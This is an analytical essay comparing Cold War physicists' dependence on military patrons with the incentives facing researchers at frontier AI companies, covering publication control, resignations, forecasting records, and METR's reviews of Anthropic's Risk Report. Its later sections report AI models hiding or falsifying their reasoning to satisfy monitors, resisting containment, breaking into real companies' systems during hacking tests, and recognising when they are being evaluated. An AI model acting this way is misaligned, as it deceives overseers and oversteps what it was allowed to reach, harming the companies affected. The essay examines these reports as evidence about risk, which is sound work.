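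Ralph Lapp, a Manhattan Project physicist and longtime Defense Department nuclear specialist, became one of the sharpest critics of this arrangement. In a June 1968 article, reprinted in The Saturday Evening Post's *50 Years Ago* (2018), he warned that the United States was becoming a "weapons culture", with vast military research projects on its campuses. Time reported that by then he had cut his ties with all government projects and was therefore free to speak. Few university physicists could have cut those ties without giving up their research.

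Access to secret information had a subtler effect, since it could lead advisers to discount public critics without being bribed. Daniel Ellsberg, a defence analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, recalled warning Henry Kissinger about this in 1968. Ellsberg said that people who receive very secret information first feel like fools for not having known it. He said they soon think everyone without it is a fool and stop learning from outsiders.

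Access to secrets also gave scientists authority. The physicist Richard Garwin often wrote with outside critics of weapons programmes. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Memories of Dick Garwin*, a colleague recalls that having Garwin as a co-author protected these critics from the standard reply that their calculations were irrelevant because they lacked access to classified information. Critics therefore needed at least one insider, who had to keep the government's trust to stay useful to them.

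Confidentiality could make an independent adviser look like a supporter. *Advice and Dissent*, a 1974 book by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, describes how officials publicly misrepresented confidential advice about whether missile defence would work. Advisers who respected the confidentiality rules could not correct the officials. Their judgement had not changed, so they had not been co-opted, but the public could not tell.

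Advisers who dissented publicly put their whole group at risk. Garwin publicly opposed two projects President Nixon favoured, a missile defence system and a supersonic airliner, as von Hippel recounts in Peace Magazine's *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025*. In 1973 Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee, on which Garwin had served, probably in part because of such dissent.

### Did military money distort physics?

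The historian Paul Forman argued in *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987) that military funding between 1940 and 1960 turned American physics away from basic questions about nature and toward techniques and devices that the armed forces could use. In his view, physicists were under the illusion that they still chose their own problems, when their patrons had already decided which fields would have money, equipment and students.

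Daniel Kevles, another historian, replied in *Cold War and Hot Physics* (1990) that money can distort physics only if physics would otherwise have followed some true course, and he doubted that anyone could say what that course was. In his view, physics is what physicists do, and somebody has always paid for it. He also stressed that physicists had helped to design the system of military support, and that this system paid for much basic research.

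Both accept that the money affected which questions physicists studied, and they differ mainly over whether to call that a distortion. *Insiders and outsiders* (Wilson, 2014) describes a case that fits both views. In the 1960s, elite government consultants considered using lasers to destroy ballistic missiles. While doing calculations and experiments for these classified studies, they founded nonlinear optics, the study of how very intense light behaves in matter. The field grew out of a military problem, as Forman would expect, but its findings were correct and many of its uses are peaceful.

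Patrons can sway scientists' policy advice more easily than their findings in physics. An experiment can show whether a laser beam spreads or narrows in a given material, whoever paid for it. But whether a country should build laser weapons depends partly on values and on guesses about an enemy, so a patron's preferences can influence the answer without any experiment exposing them.

### Wilson's argument in "Strange Stability"

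In *Strange Stability* (2025), the Harvard historian Benjamin Wilson makes a broader accusation about the scientists and strategists who created arms control as a field in the late 1950s and 1960s. Their central idea was strategic stability, a condition in which neither side would strike first even in a crisis. They recommended putting missiles in submarines and hardened silos, so that each side would know it could retaliate after an attack.

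In Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), Wilson says that these pioneers represented powerful institutions, including very successful weapons contractors, whose interests influenced their arguments. He disagrees with the traditional account, which treats them as independent experts who restrained the military. Wilson calls them "R&D elites" and says they always wanted more research and development to make better weapons. He says they applied the idea of stability inconsistently, often to justify policies they preferred for other reasons.

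The alternative was disarmament, which arms controllers called utopian because nobody could verify it, and dangerous because the first country to rearm would gain a large advantage. Wilson observes that this argument was very convenient for the organisations they represented.

The argument that disarmament would be hard to verify could be correct even though it was convenient for experts with weapons-industry contracts. People without contracts also worried about verification, and hiding a few bombs is much easier than hiding a fleet of bombers. Records of consulting work show that the experts depended on the weapons industry. Showing that they were co-opted would also require evidence that otherwise similar experts without such contracts reached different conclusions.

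### Bethe, Garwin and missile defence

Wilson's most disputed example is an article about missile defence that Garwin and Hans Bethe published in *Scientific American* in March 1968. The Johnson administration had announced a system called Sentinel, and the article became famous as a case of two insiders telling the public that such systems would not work well.

*Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026), a review essay by a technology researcher, recounts Wilson's less heroic version. In his account, Bethe and Garwin submitted a draft that supported the weapon, and the magazine's editors pushed them until the article opposed it. Both men had contracts with weapons makers at the time. Wilson made the case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in January 2026, and the Bulletin then published four replies, including one by Garwin's son and one by von Hippel, who had worked with Bethe and Garwin.

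The historian Barton Bernstein wrote the most detailed reply that concentrates on documents. Bernstein (2026), in *Responsibility in scholarship*, raises several objections:

- Garwin did not hide his work. In July 1969 he wrote to every US senator to oppose Safeguard, the successor to Sentinel, and said in the third paragraph that he had contributed to the concepts it used.
- Garwin, who worked for IBM, seems to have had no outside defence contracts after about 1952.
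- The published article said that an enemy could reduce a system's effectiveness. It was the magazine that said an enemy could nullify it. Bethe and Garwin may therefore have consistently left room for a light defence.
- Wilson quotes a 1960 committee as finding "valid arguments" on an earlier system, when it wrote that there "may be" such arguments. He also leaves out a warning in a 1965 report that deploying missile defence might be a long-term net disadvantage.

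The first two points seriously weaken the case against Garwin, but the case against Bethe is harder to judge. Bernstein doesn't dispute that Bethe had financial ties to defence contractors, but he does dispute that they shaped Bethe's views. Six of Wilson's documents come from Bethe's papers, which the government has since closed for national security reasons. Bernstein has asked Wilson to put copies online, which would be the quickest way to settle what the draft said.

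A contractor's money should have made the article friendlier to missile defence, but even on Wilson's account the published version was more hostile than the draft, and the pressure to change it came from an editor. Wilson suggests the two men "seem to have calculated" that they could oppose the Pentagon in public and remain insiders. That is possible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because the theory could then explain support for a weapon as service to the industry and opposition as a performance.

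The claim that weapons experts always wanted more weapons research is too strong in Bethe's case. In 1995, aged 89, he urged scientists in all countries to stop work on creating and improving nuclear weapons. For decades he had also supported a complete ban on nuclear tests, which would have made new warheads much harder to develop. But his clearest statement came after the Cold War, when he had little to lose by making it.

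Wilson says that some of these scientists served forces they meant to oppose "without realizing they were doing it". If he is right, Bethe's sincerity does not show that he avoided being co-opted, and scientists cannot rule out co-optation by examining their own consciences. The part of the dispute about integrity does not quite address the right question.

### Pressures on AI researchers

AI researchers who own shares in their company have a financial reason to believe that it should succeed, a reason few atomic scientists had. Two other pressures on their judgement are more like those that Cold War scientists faced.

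The first is access to models and computing power. Chandar and Frazier note in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026) that employees use models months ahead of anything the public has. They cite OpenAI's figure that AI agents there do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour. Outsiders who want to study a company's best models usually need its permission. Strauss, Moure and colleagues report in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) that companies typically restrict what academic partners can see and require approval before they publish. Academics can still study models whose weights are public, an option that physicists without a clearance lacked, but the best of those models are some months behind.

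Second, employers can control what researchers publish. In December 2020 Google asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. She objected and set conditions for staying. Google said it accepted her resignation, while she says it fired her. More recently, Brad Carson, who chairs a super PAC backed by Anthropic, told the Washington Post that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers would not let them publish. He declined to name the companies (Tiku, 2026, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*).

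Blocking a paper can change other people's views even though it doesn't change the author's. If a company publishes ten reassuring studies and withholds three worrying ones, readers will be too optimistic even if each published study is honest. So will the company's own staff if they rarely see the withheld studies.

### What company papers leave out

Strauss and colleagues tried to measure which risks companies neglect. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, they classed 1,178 as about safety and reliability. They then searched all titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses and problems that appear after a product is released, such as misinformation, medical use and persuasion.

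Only 4 percent of company papers dealt with these subjects, compared with 6 percent of university papers. The totals were 67 and 217 papers, after dividing the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. Because universities published more than twice as many papers overall, the rates are easier to compare than the counts:

| Subject | Company papers | Per 1,000 | University papers | Per 1,000 |
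|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 5.9 | 53 | 14.8 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 5.2 | 53 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 9 | 5.9 | 36 | 10.1 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 24 | 15.7 | 28 | 7.8 |
| Effects on users' behaviour | 6 | 3.9 | 16 | 4.5 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 3.3 | 16 | 4.5 |
| Audits and disclosure | 7 | 4.6 | 15 | 4.2 |
| Copyright | 2 | 1.3 | 3 | 0.8 |

Companies published on accuracy at twice the universities' rate, and on misinformation at about a third of their rate. This fits commercial motives, since customers complain about wrong answers, while research on misinformation mostly brings a company bad publicity. But the gap in medicine may exist because several of the universities have medical schools. Companies published on audits at a slightly higher rate than universities. Neither group had any papers on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, so something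 other than who paid for the research must explain why that subject was neglected.

Companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability in general, 16 percent compared with 12. They concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Academics now do most of the research on bias and ethics, which comes closer than any other topic in the data to disappearing from company research.

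Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and what they call "x-risk" ideology, a focus on unlikely but catastrophic dangers from AI itself. The second explanation is a form of self-selection, because many people joined these companies to work on catastrophic risk. Counting papers cannot separate the two explanations. That would require tracking whether researchers who studied misinformation at a university dropped it after a company hired them. It would also help to know what research the companies did but did not publish. Publications fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may have been withholding work from competitors.

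### Economists and a Fields medallist

In 2026 companies began hiring well-known scholars from outside computer science. On 23 July the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, of the University of Toronto, won a Fields Medal, and minutes later he announced that he was joining OpenAI to work on safety. Tiku also reports that three leading economists had moved to AI companies since May. Alexander Imas of the University of Chicago went to Google, and Chad Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia went to Anthropic. All four are on leave from their universities.

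Being on leave makes it easier for scholars to quit the company, which should protect their independence. It also lets the company benefit from their reputation as outsiders. In July Jones joined a Federal Reserve task force on AI. According to Anthropic, Jones joined as an independent expert.

These economists would be unusually good subjects for a before-and-after comparison. All three had already published research on the possible economic benefits of very advanced AI, so optimism from them now would not show that Anthropic or Google had changed their minds. A better sign would be if their views changed on a specific question, such as how many jobs AI will destroy or how heavily to tax AI companies, while the views of economists outside the companies did not.

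Some scholars have refused to join AI companies. Bharat Chandar, a Stanford economist who studies AI's effect on young workers, and Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, explained their choice in their article about what they call the "Silicon Tower". They worry that universities are losing the people who could help society govern AI. Scholars who refused could serve as a comparison group for the economists who left, but an imperfect one, because they were probably already more sceptical of the companies.

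Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, declared in May that he would never work for a large technology company. A friend in Congress had told him that lawmakers prefer experts with some industry affiliation. Casper told Tiku that most people on his old floor at MIT could imagine working for Anthropic one day, and that this prospect alone can narrow what researchers study and recommend. If so, comparing researchers' views before and after hiring will miss part of the effect, because they will have already adjusted. Cold War physicists hoping for a security clearance may have adjusted in the same way.

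The companies say their research helps everybody prepare. Jack Clark of Anthropic says the research produces better data for the world even when the findings reflect badly on AI. Molly Kinder, a former Brookings researcher, expects the new recruits to push for the release of more data. But economists who join for the data may not get what they most need. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time and left in May, warns that data about how people use a chatbot cannot show whether a worker is about to lose their job to AI.

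Independent scholars have patrons too. Matias, who argues for independent testing of AI, admits that this is also an argument for funding people like him. Three foundations paid for the work of Strauss and colleagues. The researchers' project campaigns for companies to disclose more, and their paper recommends the same. Unlike AI companies, none of these funders sells the product under study.

### The case for working inside

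Some dangers are visible only to insiders, who can press for fixes even if progress is slow. Robert Peurifoy, an engineer at Sandia, a weapons laboratory in New Mexico, spent much of his career trying to get the government to fix older bombs that might detonate in a fire or a plane crash. The designs were secret, so no outsider could have found the faults or campaigned to fix them. Sandia formally raised the problem in 1974, but the military resisted the cost, and the work was still unfinished in 1990, when a panel under the physicist Sidney Drell endorsed the concerns.

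The argument for staying is at least as strong for AI. Safety researchers at a frontier AI company can study the most capable models before anyone else, change how the company trains them, and object to a release before it happens. If they all left on principle, the company would replace them, probably with people who worry less. Someone who has never worked with these models may also confidently overestimate or underestimate their risks.

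Employees also do not all seem to become complacent. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. These employees stand to lose money if the models stay unreleased. If co-optation simply meant coming to approve of the company's products, few employees would hold this view.

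Wilson's argument suggests a more worrying reading. Matias takes the phrase "development without deployment" from Wilson's book, where it describes a policy under which experts oppose fielding a weapon but continue to support research on it. An AI researcher who wants to keep a model internal while training its successor holds much the same position, which lets them keep both a clear conscience and their job. However, Axios found that people inside the companies are also debating whether to train new models at all. Those who oppose training them are arguing against their own employment, which Wilson's R&D elites never did by his account.

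The case for staying is therefore good for someone with specific work that only an insider can do, and weaker for someone who mainly hopes to be influential later, because they can always find a reason to wait another year. They can guard against this by writing down in advance what would make them leave, and giving the list to a friend outside the company who will bring it up.

### "Not a safe AI company"

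Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, on the theory that people worried about AI should build frontier models themselves. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose director has advised Anthropic's competitor xAI, published a statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and that it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

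The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. They probably do not agree on what Anthropic should do, since the safety researchers presumably object to the racing and those who want faster development to the warnings.

Anthropic's founders have warned about AI while building it from the start, so their doing both is poor evidence of co-optation. The organisers' other complaint concerns a real change. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular public reports on risk. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

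Anthropic answered that pausing alone would not help anyone, because the least careful developers would then set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. The company had already used this reasoning in the October 2024 version of its policy, which said that it might lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same dangerous capabilities without them.

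Outsiders can judge this argument better than most that AI companies make, because it depends on how rivals and governments behave, which is largely public. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, Anthropic's main competitors, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, made a comparable promise not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below limits that each company would set. But the pledge was voluntary and Congress had passed no law to enforce it, so Anthropic had some reason to doubt that rivals would stop. Its founders could have foreseen that problem in 2023. A promise to pause is meant to hold when pausing becomes expensive, and Anthropic dropped this one the month it raised $30 billion from investors. Safety researchers with no stake in the company looked at the same public facts and rejected its conclusion. That is roughly the pattern co-optation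 predicts, though people who sign a critical statement are not a fair sample of independent opinion.

Anthropic announced a six-week training delay twelve days after the statement, showing that it will still slow down alone, at least briefly. It had also told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it may slow down or hold back. But the company's other research continued during the delay, so this was a fairly easy test of its willingness to slow down. A delay long enough to let a rival take the lead would be a much harder test, especially after the share sale, when Anthropic will have to explain the cost to public investors.

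## When scientists' warnings deserve belief

Most people who hear a warning from an AI researcher cannot tell whether a job or a shareholding has influenced it, and they still have to decide how much of it to believe. Credibility is the degree to which they have good reason to. It has four parts, and a scientist can be strong on one and weak on another:

- competence, or knowing the subject of the particular claim
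- lack of a stake, or gaining nothing by making the claim
- a record of being right about similar things
- claims that others can check without having to trust the scientist

| | Atomic scientists | Researchers at frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Strong on what bombs do, weaker on war and diplomacy | Strong on training and testing models, weaker on how society will respond |
| Stake | Careers and research money that depended on the government | Often shares, whose value depends on how investors see AI |
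| Record | Good on how soon rivals would have a bomb, too gloomy about nuclear war | Mostly too slow on AI progress, with little record yet on danger |
| Checking | Everyone could see what the bomb had done, but designs and most test data were secret | Anyone can test released models, but the most capable ones are unreleased |

The last part can make up for weakness in the other three, because it hardly matters who paid for the original measurement if anyone can repeat it.

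### Warnings before and after the harm

The atomic scientists did most of their public campaigning after August 1945, when people already knew from Hiroshima that one bomb could destroy a city and did not have to take a physicist's word for it. The bombing probably also made people more willing to believe the scientists on other subjects, though the scientists did not always deserve that trust.

Atomic scientists did well on questions where physics mattered most, and worse on politics. In June 1945 the Franck Report estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, while General Groves expected the Soviet Union to need up to 20. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. In the 1946 bestseller *One World or None*, Oppenheimer, Bohr, Szilard and others argued, roughly, that the world had to unite or be destroyed. The world did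 not unite, and there has been no nuclear war since. That may owe something to luck, so it does not prove that the danger was small. But a reader in 1946 had much better reason to believe the physicists about Soviet reactors than about what the Soviet government intended.

Some of the harms AI researchers warn about have already happened, such as models breaking into other companies' computers. They also warn of human extinction, which nobody could confirm afterwards. Matias cites Michael Axel, a US Navy commander who reviewed Wilson's book, as arguing that because countries rarely use nuclear weapons, policymakers felt they had to rely on experts' speculative forecasts, which made the scientists unusually influential. Most AI is different because the public uses it every day and outsiders can study the results. Officials have to rely on experts as Cold War policymakers did only when the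 warning is about future or unreleased models.

It is also harder to tell how AI researchers' financial stake affects their warnings. A physicist who called the bomb terrible was not helping to sell it, but when an AI company says its model may be dangerously capable, investors may take that as a sign that the model is valuable. In early September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk and that it would soon release the model broadly, with the most powerful hacking abilities limited at first to trusted testers. The announcement warned of the model's risks, offered reassurance about its release and advertised its abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses are sound while convincing governments that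 their models are not too risky. An interest in the share price can therefore lead a company to exaggerate danger or to play it down, and outsiders often can't tell which.

### A worked example

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much a stake can matter. Suppose a listener initially sees a 20 percent chance that a technology is dangerous. A neutral expert warns 80 percent of the time if the danger is real and 20 percent of the time if it isn't.

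Now imagine 1,000 technologies like this one. Of the 200 dangerous ones, 160 produce a warning. Of the 800 safe ones, 160 also produce a warning. Half of all warnings are therefore true, and a warning should raise the listener's estimate from 20 to 50 percent. In general,

P(danger after a warning) = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the starting estimate, *t* is the chance of a warning if there is danger, and *f* is the chance of a warning if there is none.

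| Who might warn | Warns if there is danger | Warns if there is none | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral expert | 80% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| An expert who gains from publicity | 80% | 60% | 25% | 11% |
| An expert who pays heavily for warning | 40% | 4% | 71% | 14% |

If a desire for publicity makes experts more likely to give false warnings, a warning from them is still evidence of danger, but only weak evidence. If experts stand to lose something by warning, they warn less often even when the danger is real, but they give almost no false warnings, so a warning from them is much stronger evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of *t*, the chance of a warning when the danger is real, to *f*, the chance of a warning when it isn't. This ratio is 4 for the neutral expert, 1.33 for the one who wants publicity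 and 10 for the one who stands to lose by warning.

A neutral expert's silence is quite reassuring, because that expert would probably have spoken up if they had seen a problem. Silence is much weaker evidence when it comes from people who would lose their jobs or their shares by speaking up. A company that punishes dissent therefore cannot cite a lack of complaints as evidence that nothing is wrong.

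The 71 percent estimate assumes that having to make a sacrifice deters false warnings more than true ones. It deters people who don't really believe what they are saying, but it may not deter people who sincerely believe something false. If it halved the rates of both true and false warnings, to 40 percent and 10 percent, the ratio would be 4 again and the estimate would return to 50 percent. A sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity, but it is evidence of danger only if sincere people in that position are usually right, which depends on their competence.

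Several warnings are stronger evidence than one only if they are at least partly independent. If one neutral expert's warning raises the estimate to 50 percent, a second neutral expert who reached the same conclusion separately would raise it to 80 percent. If the second expert merely repeated the first, the estimate would stay at 50 percent.

### Joseph Rotblat's silence

Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos learned almost nothing from his resignation from the Manhattan Project, although it looks like a warning that a competent person gave at personal sacrifice. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, Rotblat recalls that he joined the project to deter a German bomb. Over dinner in March 1944, he heard General Groves say that the real purpose of the American bomb was to subdue the Soviets. When it became clear late that year that Germany had given up its project, he asked to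 leave.

The security officers responded by accusing Rotblat, in a thick file, of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that the file was largely invented, and the intelligence chief conceded that it was worthless but still ordered him not to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. According to a summary of a later interview, held by the online archive Digital Commonwealth, the American authorities nearly blocked his departure.

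Rotblat's colleagues could not take his resignation as a warning because they thought he was going home for family reasons. He later asked why other scientists who had joined because of Germany did not leave too. The most common answer was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan. Still others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers if they said so. This last group had a warning to give but stayed silent, and Rotblat might have heard from more of them if he had been free to explain why he left.

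By 1985 his account was too late to affect the decisions of 1944, and some of it was hard to check. His report of Groves's remark at dinner depends on a 40-year-old memory, though Groves told the Oppenheimer hearing in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the day he took over.

One of Rotblat's more effective warnings required much less trust. In 1955 he used Japanese measurements of fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test to work out that the bomb had produced far more radioactivity than officials had suggested. He had no access to the secret design. Any physicist with the same measurements could repeat his calculation, so believing the warning did not depend on his character or his reasons for leaving Los Alamos.

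### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, could speak publicly at once when he resigned from Anthropic. He announced his resignation in seven social media posts on the evening of 8 September 2026. He had spent three years on pretraining there and at OpenAI, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. The posts had 169 million views by 13 September (paddo, *I Agree With Jacob*, 2026).

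Coxon gave up some money to do this. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees' shares start to vest after six. He still owns equity in OpenAI, but he attacked OpenAI as well, so if anything that counts in his favour. His loss was real but not ruinous, because the shares had not yet vested, his field was short of people with his skills, and he became famous overnight.

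His posts and interviews contain at least three claims, and they deserve different degrees of belief.

The people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone. Coxon was in a position to know this, and others immediately confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Some of these people may be wrong about AI, but there is little reason to doubt that they are worried.

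Coxon has less evidence for the second claim, that the race makes the companies act irresponsibly. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would lead it to skip steps in future. That prediction is about an employer he had known for four months. His willingness to say what he hadn't seen makes the rest of his account more believable.

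The third is that AI could in fact kill everyone by the end of the decade. Pretraining research prepares people to judge how fast models improve, but it is less useful for judging whether anyone can control them. Hubinger's field is closer to that question. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger agreed with Coxon and added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. But Coxon, Hubinger and Marks worked at the same company, saw much of the same evidence and may well have joined because they already took the danger seriously. Their three warnings are therefore stronger evidence than one would be, but much weaker than three from people who had never met.

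The number of views a warning gets is no reason to believe it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that people had been giving similar warnings for years. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, made a similar complaint when he resigned in 2024, and he was better qualified to make it than Coxon. By paddo's count, Coxon's posts got 28 times as many views as Leike's.

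The public also hears about employees who resign but not about those who stay. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees, and each has a one in 1,000 chance every year of quitting over a danger that does not exist. The public would still hear of about four such resignations a year. In one week of February 2026, an Anthropic researcher left partly to write poetry about the state of the world, and an OpenAI researcher left over ethical concerns, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). Knowing what share of the people who work on a danger believe in it would be more useful. Marks's remark about senior staff is a claim about such a share, and Anthropic could test it with an anonymous survey.

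### Anonymous fears

The nearest thing to such a survey is *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026), an Axios report of 24 November that drew on more than two dozen sources. The sources doubted that the companies could safely release their best internal models, and said these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. They also said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning, or write a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

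Anonymity makes these claims harder to judge because readers can't tell whether a source runs the containment tests or heard about them secondhand, which company's shares the source owns, or whether the source has raised false alarms before. Some of the people Mills spoke to didn't work at the companies. The phrase "many employees" is also imprecise. Two dozen people would be less than 1 percent of OpenAI's staff alone.

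On the other hand, the sources were not obviously trying to sell anything, since employees with shares lose money if the models stay unreleased. They also took a risk by speaking less than two months after OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. They disagreed about whether the problem was fixable, so they were not all repeating the same message.

OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic's said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead". Neither spokesperson, as Mills quotes them, denied that the staff are worried. It seems reasonable to accept that serious concern is common among people close to these models, and to wait for better evidence on what the models did. The claim about hidden reasoning is technical, so the companies could let outsiders test it.

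### Who has been right about AI so far

Nobody has a long record of predicting disasters caused by AI, because there have been few to predict. But people do have a record of predicting how fast AI would improve. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a writer who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of these forecasts by different groups. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

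| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
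| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024) | September 2026 |

The people with the largest stake in AI thus had one of the best records of predicting how fast it would advance. Anyone who dismissed the companies' timelines as marketing made their own forecasts worse. A group's record on a question is better evidence of whether to believe its warnings than a guess about its motives.

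Todd's ranking warrants caution because it covers one period of unusually fast progress, when anyone who habitually predicts rapid progress will look wise. Todd was also scoring his own forecasts, though he reports his misses, including giving AI a 7 percent chance of solving a famous mathematical problem by the end of 2027. Forecasters' errors also varied in size. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for that year was mostly close. Forecasters expected 40 percent on FrontierMath, and the best model scored 40.7. Their biggest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where they were 20 percentage points too low. This miss matters because models have since caused real harm through hacking.

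The larger limit is that Todd scored forecasts of ability and revenue, not catastrophe. A chief executive who correctly predicted very capable models may still be wrong that they will lead to catastrophe, which takes a further argument. The record does cast doubt on a popular statistic that Nolan cites from a 2022 survey, in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad from AI at 5 percent. The same series of surveys later produced the 2054 estimate. If these researchers were 28 years out on mathematics, which they know well, their 5 percent deserves little weight, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

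### What METR could check

Anthropic's own assurances are open to some of the same doubts as its employees' warnings. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend, was low for Anthropic's models at the time. The report divides this argument into eight main claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and lists its limitations. This is much better than a bare assurance, because a critic can say which claim is wrong. But several of the claims are only that something is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and it is hard to think of an observation that would prove such a claim false.

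METR has published two reviews of Anthropic's Risk Report, each on a different section. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the access that the company later announced for independent evaluators. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented and kept all its conclusions. A review on these terms can test whether Anthropic's argument is coherent, but not whether the evidence behind it is complete.

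METR published its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 5 November 2026, and had much more private data for it than for the first. It agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

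In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the critic SE Gyges (2026) doubts that METR can hold Anthropic to account. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has over it.

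These objections are fair, but they weaken some of METR's findings much more than others. Friendly assessors are likely to be too kind, so their agreement that the risk was low is weaker evidence. But their friendliness gives little or no reason to distrust their doubt about the warning threshold, because it would have made them less likely to publish that doubt. The same reasoning applies to Coxon's colleagues, who had good reasons to keep quiet.

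Preparing for outside review can also improve the evidence. In July, Anthropic disclosed that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its models broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests. The models could reach those systems because the tests had mistakenly been connected to the internet. While assembling transcripts to share with METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in some that its search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Claude did the second stage of that search, so outsiders still have to trust a company that used its own model to look for its models' misconduct. The incidents are nevertheless the firmest evidence behind the researchers' warnings, since the companies whose systems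 the models entered can confirm what happened. They are also milder evidence than they may sound, because Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because they do not yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. Cotra adds that no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A company may report good scores on alignment tests because its training taught the model to pass them. Coxon told Axios that it is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs" that models know when someone is testing them. Rotblat could base calculations on fallout measurements because physicists already agreed on what the measurements meant. AI researchers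 will need similar agreement before their warnings, or their employers' reassurances, can depend less on trust.

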